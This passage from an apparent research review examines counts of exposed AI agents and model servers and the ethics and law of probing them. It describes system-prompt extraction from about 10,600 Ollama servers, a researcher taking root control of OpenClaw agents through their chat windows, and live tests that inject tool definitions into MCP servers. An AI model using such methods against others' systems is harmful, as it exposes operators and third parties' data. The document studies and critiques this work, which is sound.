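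The figure of 135,000 can't be traced. Constantinescu describes it as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, but doesn't give the search query or say what was counted. If it refers to instances at the 42,900 addresses SecurityScorecard was reporting at about that time, the number of instances per address rose from 1.4 to more than three. A change in how SecurityScorecard counted instances is more plausible than a tripling of OpenClaw installations within a day. The company's public dashboard refreshes every 15 minutes, so later visitors can't check what it showed in February.

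Maor's figure of nearly 500,000 can't be traced either. Maor told VentureBeat that the same check had shown about 6,300 agents in OpenClaw's first week and 230,000 a week before the interview. CyberDesserts searched the same scanning service seven days after the interview and found 63,070, about an eighth as many. That search covered only the default port and three others, and counted only records from the previous day or so. The restriction to four ports probably left out many agents, since Hunt.io had found nearly half of its matches on the standard website ports, but it's unlikely to explain the whole gap. Maor's search may also have picked up pages that merely mention OpenClaw, but this can't be checked without the query.

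Cyera's two figures for the same quantity differ almost threefold. Old records may be one reason, as Censys had found that ZoomEye rescanned very few of its listed services within two days. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, an alert from Thailand's national response team, reported that approximately 65,000 to 180,000 servers were exposed. This presents two separate search results as a range, but the true number could lie outside it, since both counts could be too high or both too low.

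The highest total is also the hardest to interpret. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes a public list of 605,904 agents, 345,097 of them in China, but doesn't give the search query used to find them. The article also promotes a paid service for running agents securely.

### One Ollama survey, two very different totals

The SentinelLABS and Censys study of Ollama is better documented, and it shows how much a survey's length affects its count. The headline figure of 175,108 is the number of different hosts the researchers saw at least once in 293 days. They made 7.23 million observations of these hosts, or about 24,700 a day. If an observation means one host seen on one day, which SentinelLABS doesn't state, only about a seventh of the hosts were reachable on a typical day.

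The distribution of observations supports that reading. SentinelLABS saw about 63,000 hosts (36%) exactly once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. That averages roughly 240 observations per core host, a plausible number for machines that were online on most of the 293 days.

A figure near 25,000 is the better estimate of how many Ollama servers an attacker could find at any one time. The total of 175,108 is closer to the number of operators who exposed a server at some point during the year, but it probably overstates that number. SentinelLABS places 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Home connections often change address, so one home server could appear in the data as several short-lived hosts.

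Decoys may inflate both figures. SentinelLABS describes no step for removing them, and a decoy that is always online would be counted in the persistent core. The four decoys in *OllamaDrama*, for example, ran continuously for 84 days in 2026. Censys's count in September 2025 was about 21,100 before it removed suspected honeypots and 10,600 afterwards. The daily average of 24,700 is much closer to the first number. The two studies may have counted differently, so this comparison doesn't prove that decoys inflated the average, but the number of real servers online on a given day could be well below 25,000.

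### Churn

Churn is the share of systems seen in one scan that are gone in the next. Padilla measured it for MCP servers in *Exposed by Design*. Padilla's tool confirmed 464 servers on 21 July 2026 and 296 three days later. Of those 296, 271 had been in the first scan and 25 were new. The other 193 of the original 464 were gone, a churn of 41.6%.

At that rate, a cumulative count soon far exceeds the number of servers online at once. If the population stayed at 464 but 193 new servers replaced old ones every three days, ten scans over a month would find more than 2,200 servers, nearly five times the number online at any one time.

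Padilla attributes the churn to short-lived deployments, such as test servers that developers start and then shut down. Many MCP servers probably are short-lived, but some of the 193 may only have failed to answer in time. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers had more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by 13%. This suggests that the results depended partly on how well the tool was working on a given day.

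Even a server that is really gone may not have been repaired. The operator may have shut it down, moved it to another address with the same flaw, or put it behind a firewall without changing the software. Padilla's tool confirms only servers that answer without a login, so a server leaves the count if its operator adds a login but stays in if the operator fixes a flaw without adding one. Nine of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical disappeared. The paper's introduction describes them as "remediated or decommissioned", but its results section acknowledges that disappearance alone can't confirm a repair.

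### Did publicity reduce the number of exposed agents?

At the end of March 2026, CyberDesserts reported that the number of exposed OpenClaw agents had fallen 53% in about six weeks, from the 135,000 that SecurityScorecard counted in February to 63,070 on Censys. It credited the fall, at least in part, to public scrutiny and repeated warnings. If that were right, it would be a strong argument for publishing scan results, because operators would have acted without anyone contacting them individually.

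The fall depends on the choice of starting point. The two totals differ in the ports they cover, the age of their records and probably their unit, although CyberDesserts argues that they are comparable because both companies identify the software from its responses, not just from an open port. The same 63,070 would be a rise of 47% from SecurityScorecard's 42,900 addresses, and almost triple Censys's own January count. The methods differ in those comparisons too, so they are no better than the original one, but they show that these figures aren't enough to establish whether the number of exposed systems rose or fell.

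The count of 135,000 was also probably not the peak. Penligent, a security company, cites a report that the count on SecurityScorecard's dashboard later passed 220,000, and Maor's check in mid-March gave 230,000. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's threat intelligence chief, Jeremy Turner, said that exposure usually declines after the first scan for a vulnerability, but that OpenClaw's was still growing as more people installed it.

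If the number did fall in March, publicity is only one of several possible causes. People who had installed OpenClaw to try it out may have lost interest, and on 11 March the Chinese authorities restricted its use in state-run companies and government agencies. CyberDesserts doubts that this restriction affected many of the agents in its count, about half of which were on Chinese cloud networks. Publicity can also raise the number. Cruz found that Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked on 27 January and that the number of detected agents rose by 177% between that day and the next.

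CyberDesserts gives a more cautious account of what a fall in the number of exposed systems would mean for security, noting that an agent behind a closed port keeps all its permissions.

A fair test of publicity's effect would require running the same query on one scanning service every day, starting well before the first warnings, and comparing OpenClaw with similar software that had received no attention. Cruz's daily scans of a single port came closest, but they ended on 8 February, the day before SecurityScorecard published its survey.

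## Where observing a system becomes using it

A scan can count the agents that respond, but to find out whether a stranger could use one or break into it, researchers usually have to try. Studies of exposed AI services therefore tend to drift from looking at servers to interacting with them. A good deal of research falls between loading the front page of an agent's control panel, which few operators would object to, and reading the operator's messages, which most would.

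### A scale of contact

The table arranges the common kinds of contact roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Contact | Cost to the operator | Privacy | Risk to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a stored record | None beyond the original scan | May link an address to a person or company | None |
| Loading a public page | One web request | Whatever the page shows | Almost none, though it may set off an alarm |
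| Asking for software metadata | A few small requests | Version numbers, names of models | Very small |
| Listing an agent's tools | A few small requests | Which accounts and databases the agent can reach | Very small |
| Prompting the model | Computing time, or fees to an AI company | Answers may contain private instructions or data | Small for a model server, unpredictable for an agent |
| Reading stored content | Small | Messages, files, passwords, other people's records | Small |
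| Testing for flaws | Varies | A successful test may return private data | May change data or crash the program |

A server's list of tools can reveal a lot even if the researcher never calls one. If the list includes a tool for searching patient files, the researcher learns that a medical practice probably runs the server and has left it open. But the researcher has still only read the server's description of itself, which the list is meant to provide.

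Prompting is different because the server then does its normal work for someone other than its operator. A bare model server only returns text, but an agent may act on the prompt. A researcher's prompt could also stay in the agent's memory after the exchange ends. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, found that OpenClaw stores web pages, its user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, with no expiry date and no record of which to trust.

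The table's order is approximate. Copying one file of passwords uses less computing time than one prompt and does far more harm. Testing for flaws can mean comparing a version number with a list, which is harmless, or running a command on someone's machine.

The most defensible line between observing an agent and using it falls between listing its tools and prompting its model. Listing the tools returns a description of the server, while going further makes the server do work for the researcher or return data it holds. Crossing that line isn't always wrong, but a researcher needs a better reason to do it than curiosity about how many agents are exposed.

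### Principles, etiquette and conference rules

The best-known ethical principles for this kind of research come from Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, which adapts the ethics of medical research to computing. There are four:

- **Respect for persons.** People take part voluntarily and after giving informed consent. Researchers also owe consideration to people who are not the subject of a study but whom it affects.
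- **Beneficence.** Researchers avoid doing harm, and they weigh the probable benefits of a study against its probable harms.
- **Justice.** Researchers choose their subjects fairly and don't load the burdens of a study onto one group while another enjoys the benefits.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers check which laws apply, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

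*The Menlo Report* bases the need for ethical review on whether research could harm humans, directly or through the systems they depend on, so researchers aren't exempt just because they study machines.

Nobody can obtain informed consent from thousands of unknown operators before a scan. *The Menlo Report* addresses this through the waiver of consent in American rules on human research. The waiver is available if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without it, and the subjects receive further information afterwards when appropriate. An ethics board decides whether a study meets these conditions. Universities have such boards, but many security companies and independent researchers don't, so they decide for themselves whether their own studies qualify.

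ZMap's developers published an etiquette for scanning itself when they released the tool in 2013. They advise people who scan to identify themselves, through a web page and a descriptive name for the machine that sends the traffic, and to explain what the scan is for. They also advise making scans no larger or more frequent than the research needs, spreading the traffic over time, and giving anyone who objects an easy way to opt out. The developers followed this advice for about 200 scans in a year and heard from 145 recipients. They excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who together held 0.11% of public IPv4 addresses.

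That looks like a low rate of objection, but it is hard to know how many of the others noticed. The etiquette also suits the kind of contact it was written for, a single small packet to each address. Even harmless scans create noise for administrators who are watching for attacks, as Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*. An opt-out works reasonably well against a weekly scan, but it does little for someone whose server receives one prompt in a one-off experiment, and nothing for an operator who doesn't know that the server is public. ZMap's developers told users not to exploit flaws or access protected resources, but they didn't discuss resources that should have been protected and weren't.

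USENIX, an association that runs one of the main academic security conferences, required every paper for 2026 to include an ethics appendix. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) covers experiments with live systems whose owners haven't consented. Researchers must consider the burden on the provider (including processor time and staff effort), the risk of corrupting the system's state, and the effect on its other users. They should look for ways to reduce even small risks, such as running a smaller experiment or using a different method, even if it is harder. Precedent in earlier studies is not sufficient justification.

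For 2027, USENIX has made the appendix optional, though it strongly encourages authors to write one. It can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, but it expects established research approaches to need only limited ethical analysis. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the 2026 warning about precedent, because prompting or testing thousands of strangers' servers becomes an established approach once enough people have done it.

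A company that publishes on its own website doesn't have to satisfy a conference committee, but ethical guidance is usually written for companies too. Learmonth et al. (2026) address their draft advice in *Safe Internet Measurement* to academic, industry and civil society researchers.

### Two questions for 10,600 model servers

In September 2025, Censys sent two questions to some 10,600 Ollama servers, asking what each server's purpose was and what its prompt was. Censys put both questions to every model that a server listed, so a server with several models received them several times. Roughly 1,500 servers answered, and 1,122 of those answered both questions.

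The burden on each operator was probably tiny. About 87% of the models running on these servers were under 10 gigabytes, small enough to answer a short question quickly on decent hardware. The burden wasn't always negligible, though, because Ollama has to load a model into memory if it isn't already there, and on a modest machine that can delay other users.

Privacy is the larger concern. The question about the prompt invites a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions an operator writes to shape how the model behaves, so Censys was using the model to get at stored content. Most of the common answers were stock introductions. But the full set fell into 812 clusters, and some answers disclosed what a server was for, including one religious assistant and numerous services related to mental health. Censys printed a selection without addresses and remarked that the rarer answers could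 help a malicious actor. (A model asked for its prompt may also invent one, so some of these disclosures could be fiction.)

Censys justified the experiment as a way to "demonstrate the exposure in practice rather than only in theory". This justification has some merit, because stored records could not have shown that only about one server in seven would answer. That result usefully corrects the idea that anyone can use every exposed model server.

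The experiment didn't have to be so large, however. A random sample of 1,000 servers would have given the response rate to within about two percentage points and left more than 9,000 operators alone. Requesting a single fixed word would have shown that a model was usable, without touching its instructions. Under the USENIX rules, researchers should consider reductions like these. Censys's article has no ethics statement and no information on whether the prompts came from machines identified as belonging to Censys.

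### Testing with one's own accounts

Zhou and colleagues were more careful. They used accounts they had created themselves to test the login systems of 119 of the MCP servers they had confirmed were live, looking for flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's account. When a full attack required somebody else's account, they stopped after confirming the weakness and tried the remaining steps in a controlled environment. These limits weaken the evidence only slightly, because a login system that mishandles a researcher's account will very likely mishandle other people's.

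Even so, the tests left traces. One checked whether a server would register an unknown application that sends login codes to an outside address, and 114 of the 119 servers did. Each successful test presumably added an entry to the server's list of registered applications. The harm is slight, but this changes a live system, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention it in their ethics statement or discuss removing the entries.

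In a more serious episode from the same paper, Zhou and colleagues randomly picked servers that required no login to see what they exposed. Most were tests or demonstrations. One belonged to a company's customer-management system and let anyone query more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had intended the server for internal use. The researchers reported the exposure.

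The paper doesn't explain how the researchers established that the information was real, or how many records they saw. A tool's name and description can suggest that it connects to a customer database, but confirming that the customers exist probably requires looking at a few records. The ethics statement fits this case poorly. It rules out using login tokens to read real users' data, but this server needed no token. It also rules out invoking sensitive tools "at scale", which doesn't exclude invoking them a few times.

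Reporting the server was plainly better than leaving it open, and looking at a handful of records to do so seems defensible. But the people in the database had even less say than the operator, who had at least installed the software. *The Menlo Report* calls such people secondary stakeholders, and a study that samples open servers at random will keep finding their data. It needs a rule, written before the first query, that researchers who find real data will stop, keep none of it and report the exposure.

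### Entering the control panels

According to MITRE, a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels on 25 January 2026. The researcher read credentials for various connected applications from the agent's configuration file. Then, by typing into the chat window, they got the agent to use its skills and gained full control (root access) of the container running the software.

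This went beyond observation. In a catalogue meant to help defenders, MITRE describes it as an attack. Its summary gives no sign that any operator had agreed, and doesn't record how many of the panels the researcher entered.

A test on a private copy could have shown most of what the episode demonstrated. OpenClaw is free to install, so a researcher can put a fake password in a test installation and see whether a stranger can read it. Examining live systems also showed that real operators had left real credentials within reach, which matters for judging how urgent the problem is. But even if the researcher means well, once an operator learns that a stranger has read the configuration file, it is prudent to replace every password and key in it, because the operator can't verify what the stranger kept.

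### Live flaw tests on 414 servers

Among the large-scale studies in this literature, *Exposed by Design* went furthest in interacting with the systems it tested. Padilla's testing software has 34 modules, of which 13 examine a server's description of itself and 21 interact with the running system. Padilla applied it to 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and reported 68 flaws. Broadly, the live tests check whether a server passes a stranger's input unchecked to a database, a command line or a language model, whether it gives out files it shouldn't, and whether a visitor can make it contact addresses on its private network. After a serious finding, Padilla wrote a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server. Padilla left out the tests designed to overload a server.

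The paper's ethics statement is longer than most and is organised around the Menlo principles. Under respect for persons, it lists two facts: the servers were publicly reachable without a login, and Padilla neither collected nor kept personally identifiable data. The second is good practice, but neither has much to do with whether the operators had a choice.

Padilla writes that testing was confined to servers with no authentication requirement, but the paper's own figures cast doubt on this. Of the 414 servers tested, 34 used OAuth. And of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, Padilla counts only 106 whose tools anyone could call without a credential. The study confirmed 640 different servers in total, so 176 were not in that run. Even if all 176 were open, there would be only 282 open servers, 132 fewer than Padilla tested. The count of 106 may leave out servers for some other reason, such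 as having no tools to call. The gap also doesn't mean that Padilla got past anyone's login, since a server can protect its tools and still answer other requests.

Some of the tests may have taken data from the servers, although Padilla states that no data left any of them. In the database test, the evidence of a flaw was a response much larger than normal, which Padilla interprets as the server returning additional rows. If so, those rows reached the researcher's machine. Padilla may well not have looked at them, and deleting them unread is the right thing to do, but the operator has only Padilla's word for it. The tests for unprotected files can also transfer data, because one sign of success is a response containing file contents.

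Padilla gives conflicting accounts of the tests that try to reach a cloud provider's internal service, where a server's temporary credentials are often available. According to the ethics section, Padilla relied on timing and retrieved no content. In the methods section, however, either a long delay or recognisable content counts as confirmation, and according to the passage on limits, the evidence filed with a report may still contain retrieved material. Timing is less intrusive than retrieving content, but it is weaker evidence. In Padilla's example, the server took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, which can also mean that it tried to connect and timed out.

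One of the tests modifies the server when it succeeds, although Padilla also describes the tests as leaving the servers unmodified. It sends a request with a new tool definition hidden inside it, then checks whether the server's list of tools has changed. The broader problem is that the software sends its test inputs to each tool a server offers. Calling a tool that searches documents does no damage, but calling one that sends messages or creates or deletes records can, even with a harmless input. Padilla describes no step for skipping such tools.

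The methods and ethics sections both give a limit of three simultaneous connections for large shared hosting platforms, but they differ on the other operators, who are least able to absorb a burst of traffic. For them, the methods section describes unrestricted concurrent probing by default, while the ethics section gives a limit of one connection for each standalone address. Padilla may have used stricter settings than the software's defaults, or the limits may apply to different stages of the work, but Padilla doesn't explain the difference. A connection limit would protect operators only partially anyway, because the testing software can send several requests at once over a single connection. Padilla doesn't mention an opt-out, or whether the requests identified their sender.

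The statement covers beneficence and respect for law and public interest but leaves out justice, which is relevant because of who the operators were. Padilla reports that most MCP server authors are individual developers without any process for handling security reports. Testing only servers without a login concentrates the burden on people who know less about security and spares companies with strict access controls. *The Menlo Report* warns against arbitrarily targeting people by their technical competency, and against choosing a population because it is convenient. Padilla could reply that the choice wasn't arbitrary, since unprotected servers were the subject of the study and their operators stood to gain most from a repair. That answer is reasonable, and the paper would be better if it had included it.

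All three flaws that Padilla describes in detail led to fixes, but each fix was a change to the software, and Padilla filed the reports against named packages and versions. Where the code is available, a researcher can install the same package on a private machine, fill it with invented data and attack it there. Padilla argues that live servers can differ from their published code. This matters for some flaws, because reaching a cloud provider's internal service depends partly on where the server runs. But if the flaw is that the code assembles a database query unsafely, a private copy would very probably have shown it too. Live contact could then have been limited to checking which version an operator was running.

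### Does an open service imply consent?

Zhou and colleagues and Padilla both stress that they tested only publicly reachable systems. They seem to think that an operator who leaves a service open has agreed to visitors, or at least can't complain about them.

People load a website's front page without asking its owner for permission. Web servers have a standard response for refusing visitors who haven't logged in, so a visitor who gets an ordinary response has some reason to think the request was welcome. Many MCP servers are open deliberately. A researcher who treated every open service as private would have to avoid the ones that were meant to be public, and would learn nothing about the rest.

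An open service is evidence of consent only if the operator chose to open it. Informed consent, as *The Menlo Report* defines it, requires notice, comprehension and voluntariness, and an operator who doesn't know that the agent is public has none of these. The studies provide evidence that many operators don't know. The company with the customer database, for example, thought its server was internal. Padilla attributes missing logins to the protocol's history and to tools that create an open server by default, and explicitly not to negligence by individual developers. If that is right, a missing login reflects the default much more than the operator's wishes. A researcher can't easily report that thousands of people have exposed their systems by mistake and also treat the exposure as permission.

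A defender of live testing can drop the claim about consent and argue instead that attackers send the same requests every day without asking, so a careful researcher adds almost no risk and may get the flaw repaired. This is a better argument, but it covers only harms that the operator would suffer anyway, so it doesn't justify a test that deletes a record no attacker had touched. The USENIX guidelines also count a violation of someone's rights, including privacy, as a negative outcome even if no tangible harm follows. For anyone who accepts that, an earlier intrusion by an attacker doesn't justify another by a researcher.

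The waiver is a sounder basis than implied consent for most of this work. Loading a page or completing a handshake meets both conditions, because the risk is minimal and asking everyone first is impossible. Sending a harmless prompt to a sample of model servers could probably qualify too. Live flaw tests are less likely to meet them, because the researcher may not know what a tool will do and there are far fewer operators to ask. Padilla found a private or public channel for reporting all 68 flaws, so it was often possible to contact somebody before running the final demonstration. That person would usually have been the software's maintainer, not necessarily the operator, and by Padilla's account some maintainers didn't reply for weeks. A researcher who gets no reply can still report the suspected flaw without proving it on someone else's machine.

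## Unauthorised access, safe harbours and data protection in law

Hacking laws make it an offence to access someone else's computer without permission. Guessing a password is clearly an offence, but it is less clear whether connecting to an exposed agent with no login is one, because the operator has neither given permission nor indicated that access is forbidden. No appeal court appears to have ruled on such a case, so researchers have to reason from decisions about websites, police databases and port scans.

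A researcher who breaks no hacking law may still breach data protection law, which governs what they store and publish about people.

### American law and the missing login

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The offence most relevant to scanning is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information from it. The law protects any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every machine on the internet. An agent's list of tools is information, so the dispute would be over whether the access was authorised.

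The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court decided that misusing the database did not exceed his authorised access, because that phrase covers only people who enter files that are closed to them. It described liability as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it.

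The case did not involve a service with no login, though its reasoning sounds helpful there. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies do too. A commentator on the legal site Lawfare noticed that the next footnote seems to favour logins as the test. If only logins count, an agent without one is open, but if written rules count as well, a notice on its front page might be enough to close it.

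The Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022) comes closer. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles with automated software and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter in 2017 demanding that it stop. hiQ won a court order letting it continue, and the appeal judges upheld it. They thought it likely that viewing data on a network that generally permits public access "will not constitute access without authorization under the CFAA", in a passage quoted by the law firm Troutman. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), they reasoned that "without authorization" makes sense only where people ordinarily need permission, and nobody needs permission to open a public web page.

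That was a preliminary ruling. Because hiQ stood to lose its business, it had to show only that its case raised serious questions, so the court did not finally decide whether the copying was lawful. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which is a separate kind of liability.

It's unclear how far the reasoning in hiQ protects someone who visits an exposed agent. A scanner can reach the agent as easily as a public LinkedIn profile, but LinkedIn's members chose to make their profiles public, and many operators of agents didn't. A prosecutor could argue that people ordinarily need permission to enter a stranger's personal assistant, and that the lack of a password isn't permission. The researcher could reply that a visitor can't tell a deliberate opening from an accidental one, and that people should have fair warning of what is criminal. The researcher's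 argument seems better for a request that any ordinary visitor might send, but it weakens as the visit gets more intrusive.

*United States v. Auernheimer* (2014) has the closest facts, because AT&T had made the information public by accident. Its website returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent the right identification number. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Andrew Auernheimer passed them to the news site Gawker. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

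The appeal court threw out Auernheimer's conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. He had spent more than a year in prison by then. In a footnote, the judges added that the trial had produced no evidence that the program broke through a password or any other barrier in the code. Researchers like to cite the footnote, but it concerned New Jersey's computer crime law and didn't decide the case.

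The newest appeal ruling is about who accesses a website when an AI assistant acts for a user. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon wanted to keep out an AI assistant that shopped on its website for users of Perplexity's browser. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had accessed them using the assistant as a tool. The judges limited this to the evidence before them and declined to set rules for AI agents in general.

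The ruling is a warning to researchers who use AI agents to scan. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on the law of security research, using a tool does not excuse a lack of authorisation.

### What federal prosecutors have promised

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases over good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote the security of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users.

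The definition does not require researchers to contact the operator. A researcher who lists the tools of a thousand agents and publishes a count without contacting any operators can still meet it. Publishing the agents' addresses would be harder to justify under the definition, because prosecutors could ask how that promoted the security of the agents' users. A company that scans mainly to advertise its own product might also fall outside the definition because of the word "solely".

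The policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. This helps researchers who visit open servers, but the policy lists a defendant's statements as possible evidence of knowledge, and a researcher's report that describes the exposure as accidental could be such a statement.

The department treats a person as unauthorised once they have received and understood a clear written demand from an operator to stop. LinkedIn had sent hiQ such a demand, but the judges still thought hiQ's access to public pages was probably lawful. Even so, a careful researcher who receives such a demand will stop.

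The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and it gives nobody a right to enforce against them. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes this criticism and calls the policy only an agreement to exercise restraint. A later administration could withdraw it. State prosecutors and anyone who wants to sue can ignore it.

In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets approved private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to *Policy Pulse*, the memorandum did not amend the CFAA or mention good-faith research. New state AI laws are also unlikely to protect such research. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), disclose.io examined ten bills on advanced AI. The bills regulate developers, and none includes a safe harbour for research done with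 AI.

### Civil claims

A private plaintiff under the CFAA has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. This threshold protects researchers who make light contact with many machines, because one prompt to a small model costs the operator a fraction of a cent. Even if a researcher has prompted 10,000 servers, the Act allows losses from a related course of conduct across other computers to be added up only in cases brought by the government.

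*Moulton v. VC3*, decided by a federal trial court in Georgia in November 2000, is the case usually cited on port scans. Scott Moulton had scanned another contractor's servers without permission and run a throughput test, which measures how quickly a connection carries data. According to Samson, in *Scott Moulton and Network Installation Computer Services, Inc. v. VC3*, the court held that this violated neither the CFAA nor Georgia's computer crime law. According to a summary on the Information Security News mailing list, the court found that a slowdown nobody could perceive was not damage under the state law, and that the money spent investigating the scan was not damage under the federal law because the scan had not impaired the network.

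*Moulton* is a trial court's decision, so it binds no other court, although people sometimes cite it as if it had made port scanning legal everywhere in the United States. The court based its decision on whether the scanning had caused damage, and hardly at all on whether it was permitted. Part of the decision is also out of date, because in 2001 Congress added a definition of "loss" that includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. An operator can now try to claim the cost of an investigation, which *Moulton* excluded.

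Courts have not settled what counts as loss. The Supreme Court remarked in *Van Buren* that the definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. The trial judge in Amazon's case nevertheless counted the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block the assistant, and the Ninth Circuit reversed on other grounds without reviewing that point. If a stranger reads an agent's configuration file and the company running the agent pays someone to find out what else the stranger did, the bill could pass the $5,000 threshold in a day.

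State laws can be broader than federal law. California makes it an offence to access a computer knowingly and without permission. Its definition of access includes causing a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions to process data, which fairly describes prompting a language model. The law also lets the owner sue without meeting the federal $5,000 minimum.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) collected the experiences of dozens of American and British researchers, who named contract law far more often than any other legal risk. The CFAA came second and defamation fourth. Visitors to an exposed agent seldom have to accept any terms, so contract law matters here mainly because scanning services have their own terms. Defamation becomes a risk when a researcher names a company and the company disputes the finding.

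Some participants had abandoned projects or kept flaws to themselves for fear of legal trouble. One participant who had emailed people to warn them of a security incident described a visit from armed police. American law therefore discourages researchers from contacting operators, because doing so gives them no formal protection and identifies them to the person best placed to complain.

### The United Kingdom

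Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor the consent of someone who does. The offence doesn't require breaking through a barrier, so a missing password is relevant only as evidence of consent or of what the visitor believed.

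English judges accept that consent can be implied. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had flooded a former employer with emails. The High Court reasoned that anyone who runs a mail server consents to receiving ordinary email but not to a flood meant to disrupt it. The case involved a different offence under the Act, but if the same reasoning applies to visiting a web server, its operator has probably consented to visitors loading the front page. It is much less clear that the operator has consented to strangers giving instructions to an agent.

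Good intentions are no defence to a charge of unauthorised access. In 2005 a London court convicted and fined Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal, then suspected that its website was fake and tested it by typing an altered web address. The decision binds no other court, but British researchers still mention it. His test was less intrusive than some that academics have recently run on MCP servers.

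The government has promised to change this. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged on 3 December 2025 to create a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Jarvis's written answer *Cybersecurity* (February 2026) described a review that was still under way. The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included the reform.

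The plans were narrow. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article on the news site The Record, cites people briefed on the plans who said the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. The researcher would have to be a British national, hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council and do the tests personally. About 300 people had that accreditation. The researcher would also have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming it.

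That last condition would cause problems for research on exposed agents. If the missing login is itself the vulnerability, the defence might end before the researcher had listed any tools. The personal testing rule is also a problem, because internet scans are automated and the plans didn't address tests run by an AI system. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. Unless Parliament passes a defence and brings it into force, British researchers, like American ones, can rely only on prosecutors' discretion, and Britain has no published policy as specific as the American one.

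### European rules, and the duty to report

The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right when it is committed by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. An agent open to anyone has little or no security to infringe. But the directive only sets a minimum, so member states can also punish access that infringes no security measure.

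In Belgium, the offence of hacking from outside requires only that the person knows they have no right to enter. Germany stays closer to the directive, since its offence requires that the data be specially protected against unauthorised access and that the intruder overcome that protection. German courts don't require much protection, though. In a case involving the software company Modern Solution, a programmer found a database password stored in readable form inside a program, used it, and discovered that the customer data of many online shops was open to anyone who did the same. A court fined him €3,000 in 2024, although he had helped to make the flaw known, and higher courts upheld the conviction.

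NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, gives only national response teams an explicit power to carry out "non-intrusive" scanning of publicly accessible systems belonging to the essential and important organisations it regulates. The scanning must not disrupt services, and its purpose is to find vulnerable or badly configured systems and inform the organisations concerned. Private researchers can't rely on this power, and it doesn't cover agents run by hobbyists, who aren't regulated organisations. But it suggests that when European legislators authorised scanning, they expected those doing it to notify the operators of the systems they found.

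National safe harbours for private researchers mostly contain the same idea.

| Rule | Status | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| US charging policy, 2022 | In use; guidance for federal prosecutors | No duty |
| Belgium, NIS2 law of 2024 | In force | First report to the operator and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, full report within 72 hours |
| Portugal, Article 8.º-A, 2025 | Enacted | Immediate report to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
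| Germany, ministry draft of 2024 | Lapsed | Researcher must intend to inform the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office |
| Latvia, draft of July 2026 | Consultation ended in August 2026 | Covers only what is needed to identify, verify and report a flaw |
| United Kingdom, plans of May 2026 | Terms unsettled | Pledge covers researchers who find and report flaws |

The Belgian rule is the strictest about publication. It protects researchers only if they act without intent to harm, do no more than is necessary to verify and report the flaw, and get the national centre's agreement before disclosing it publicly.

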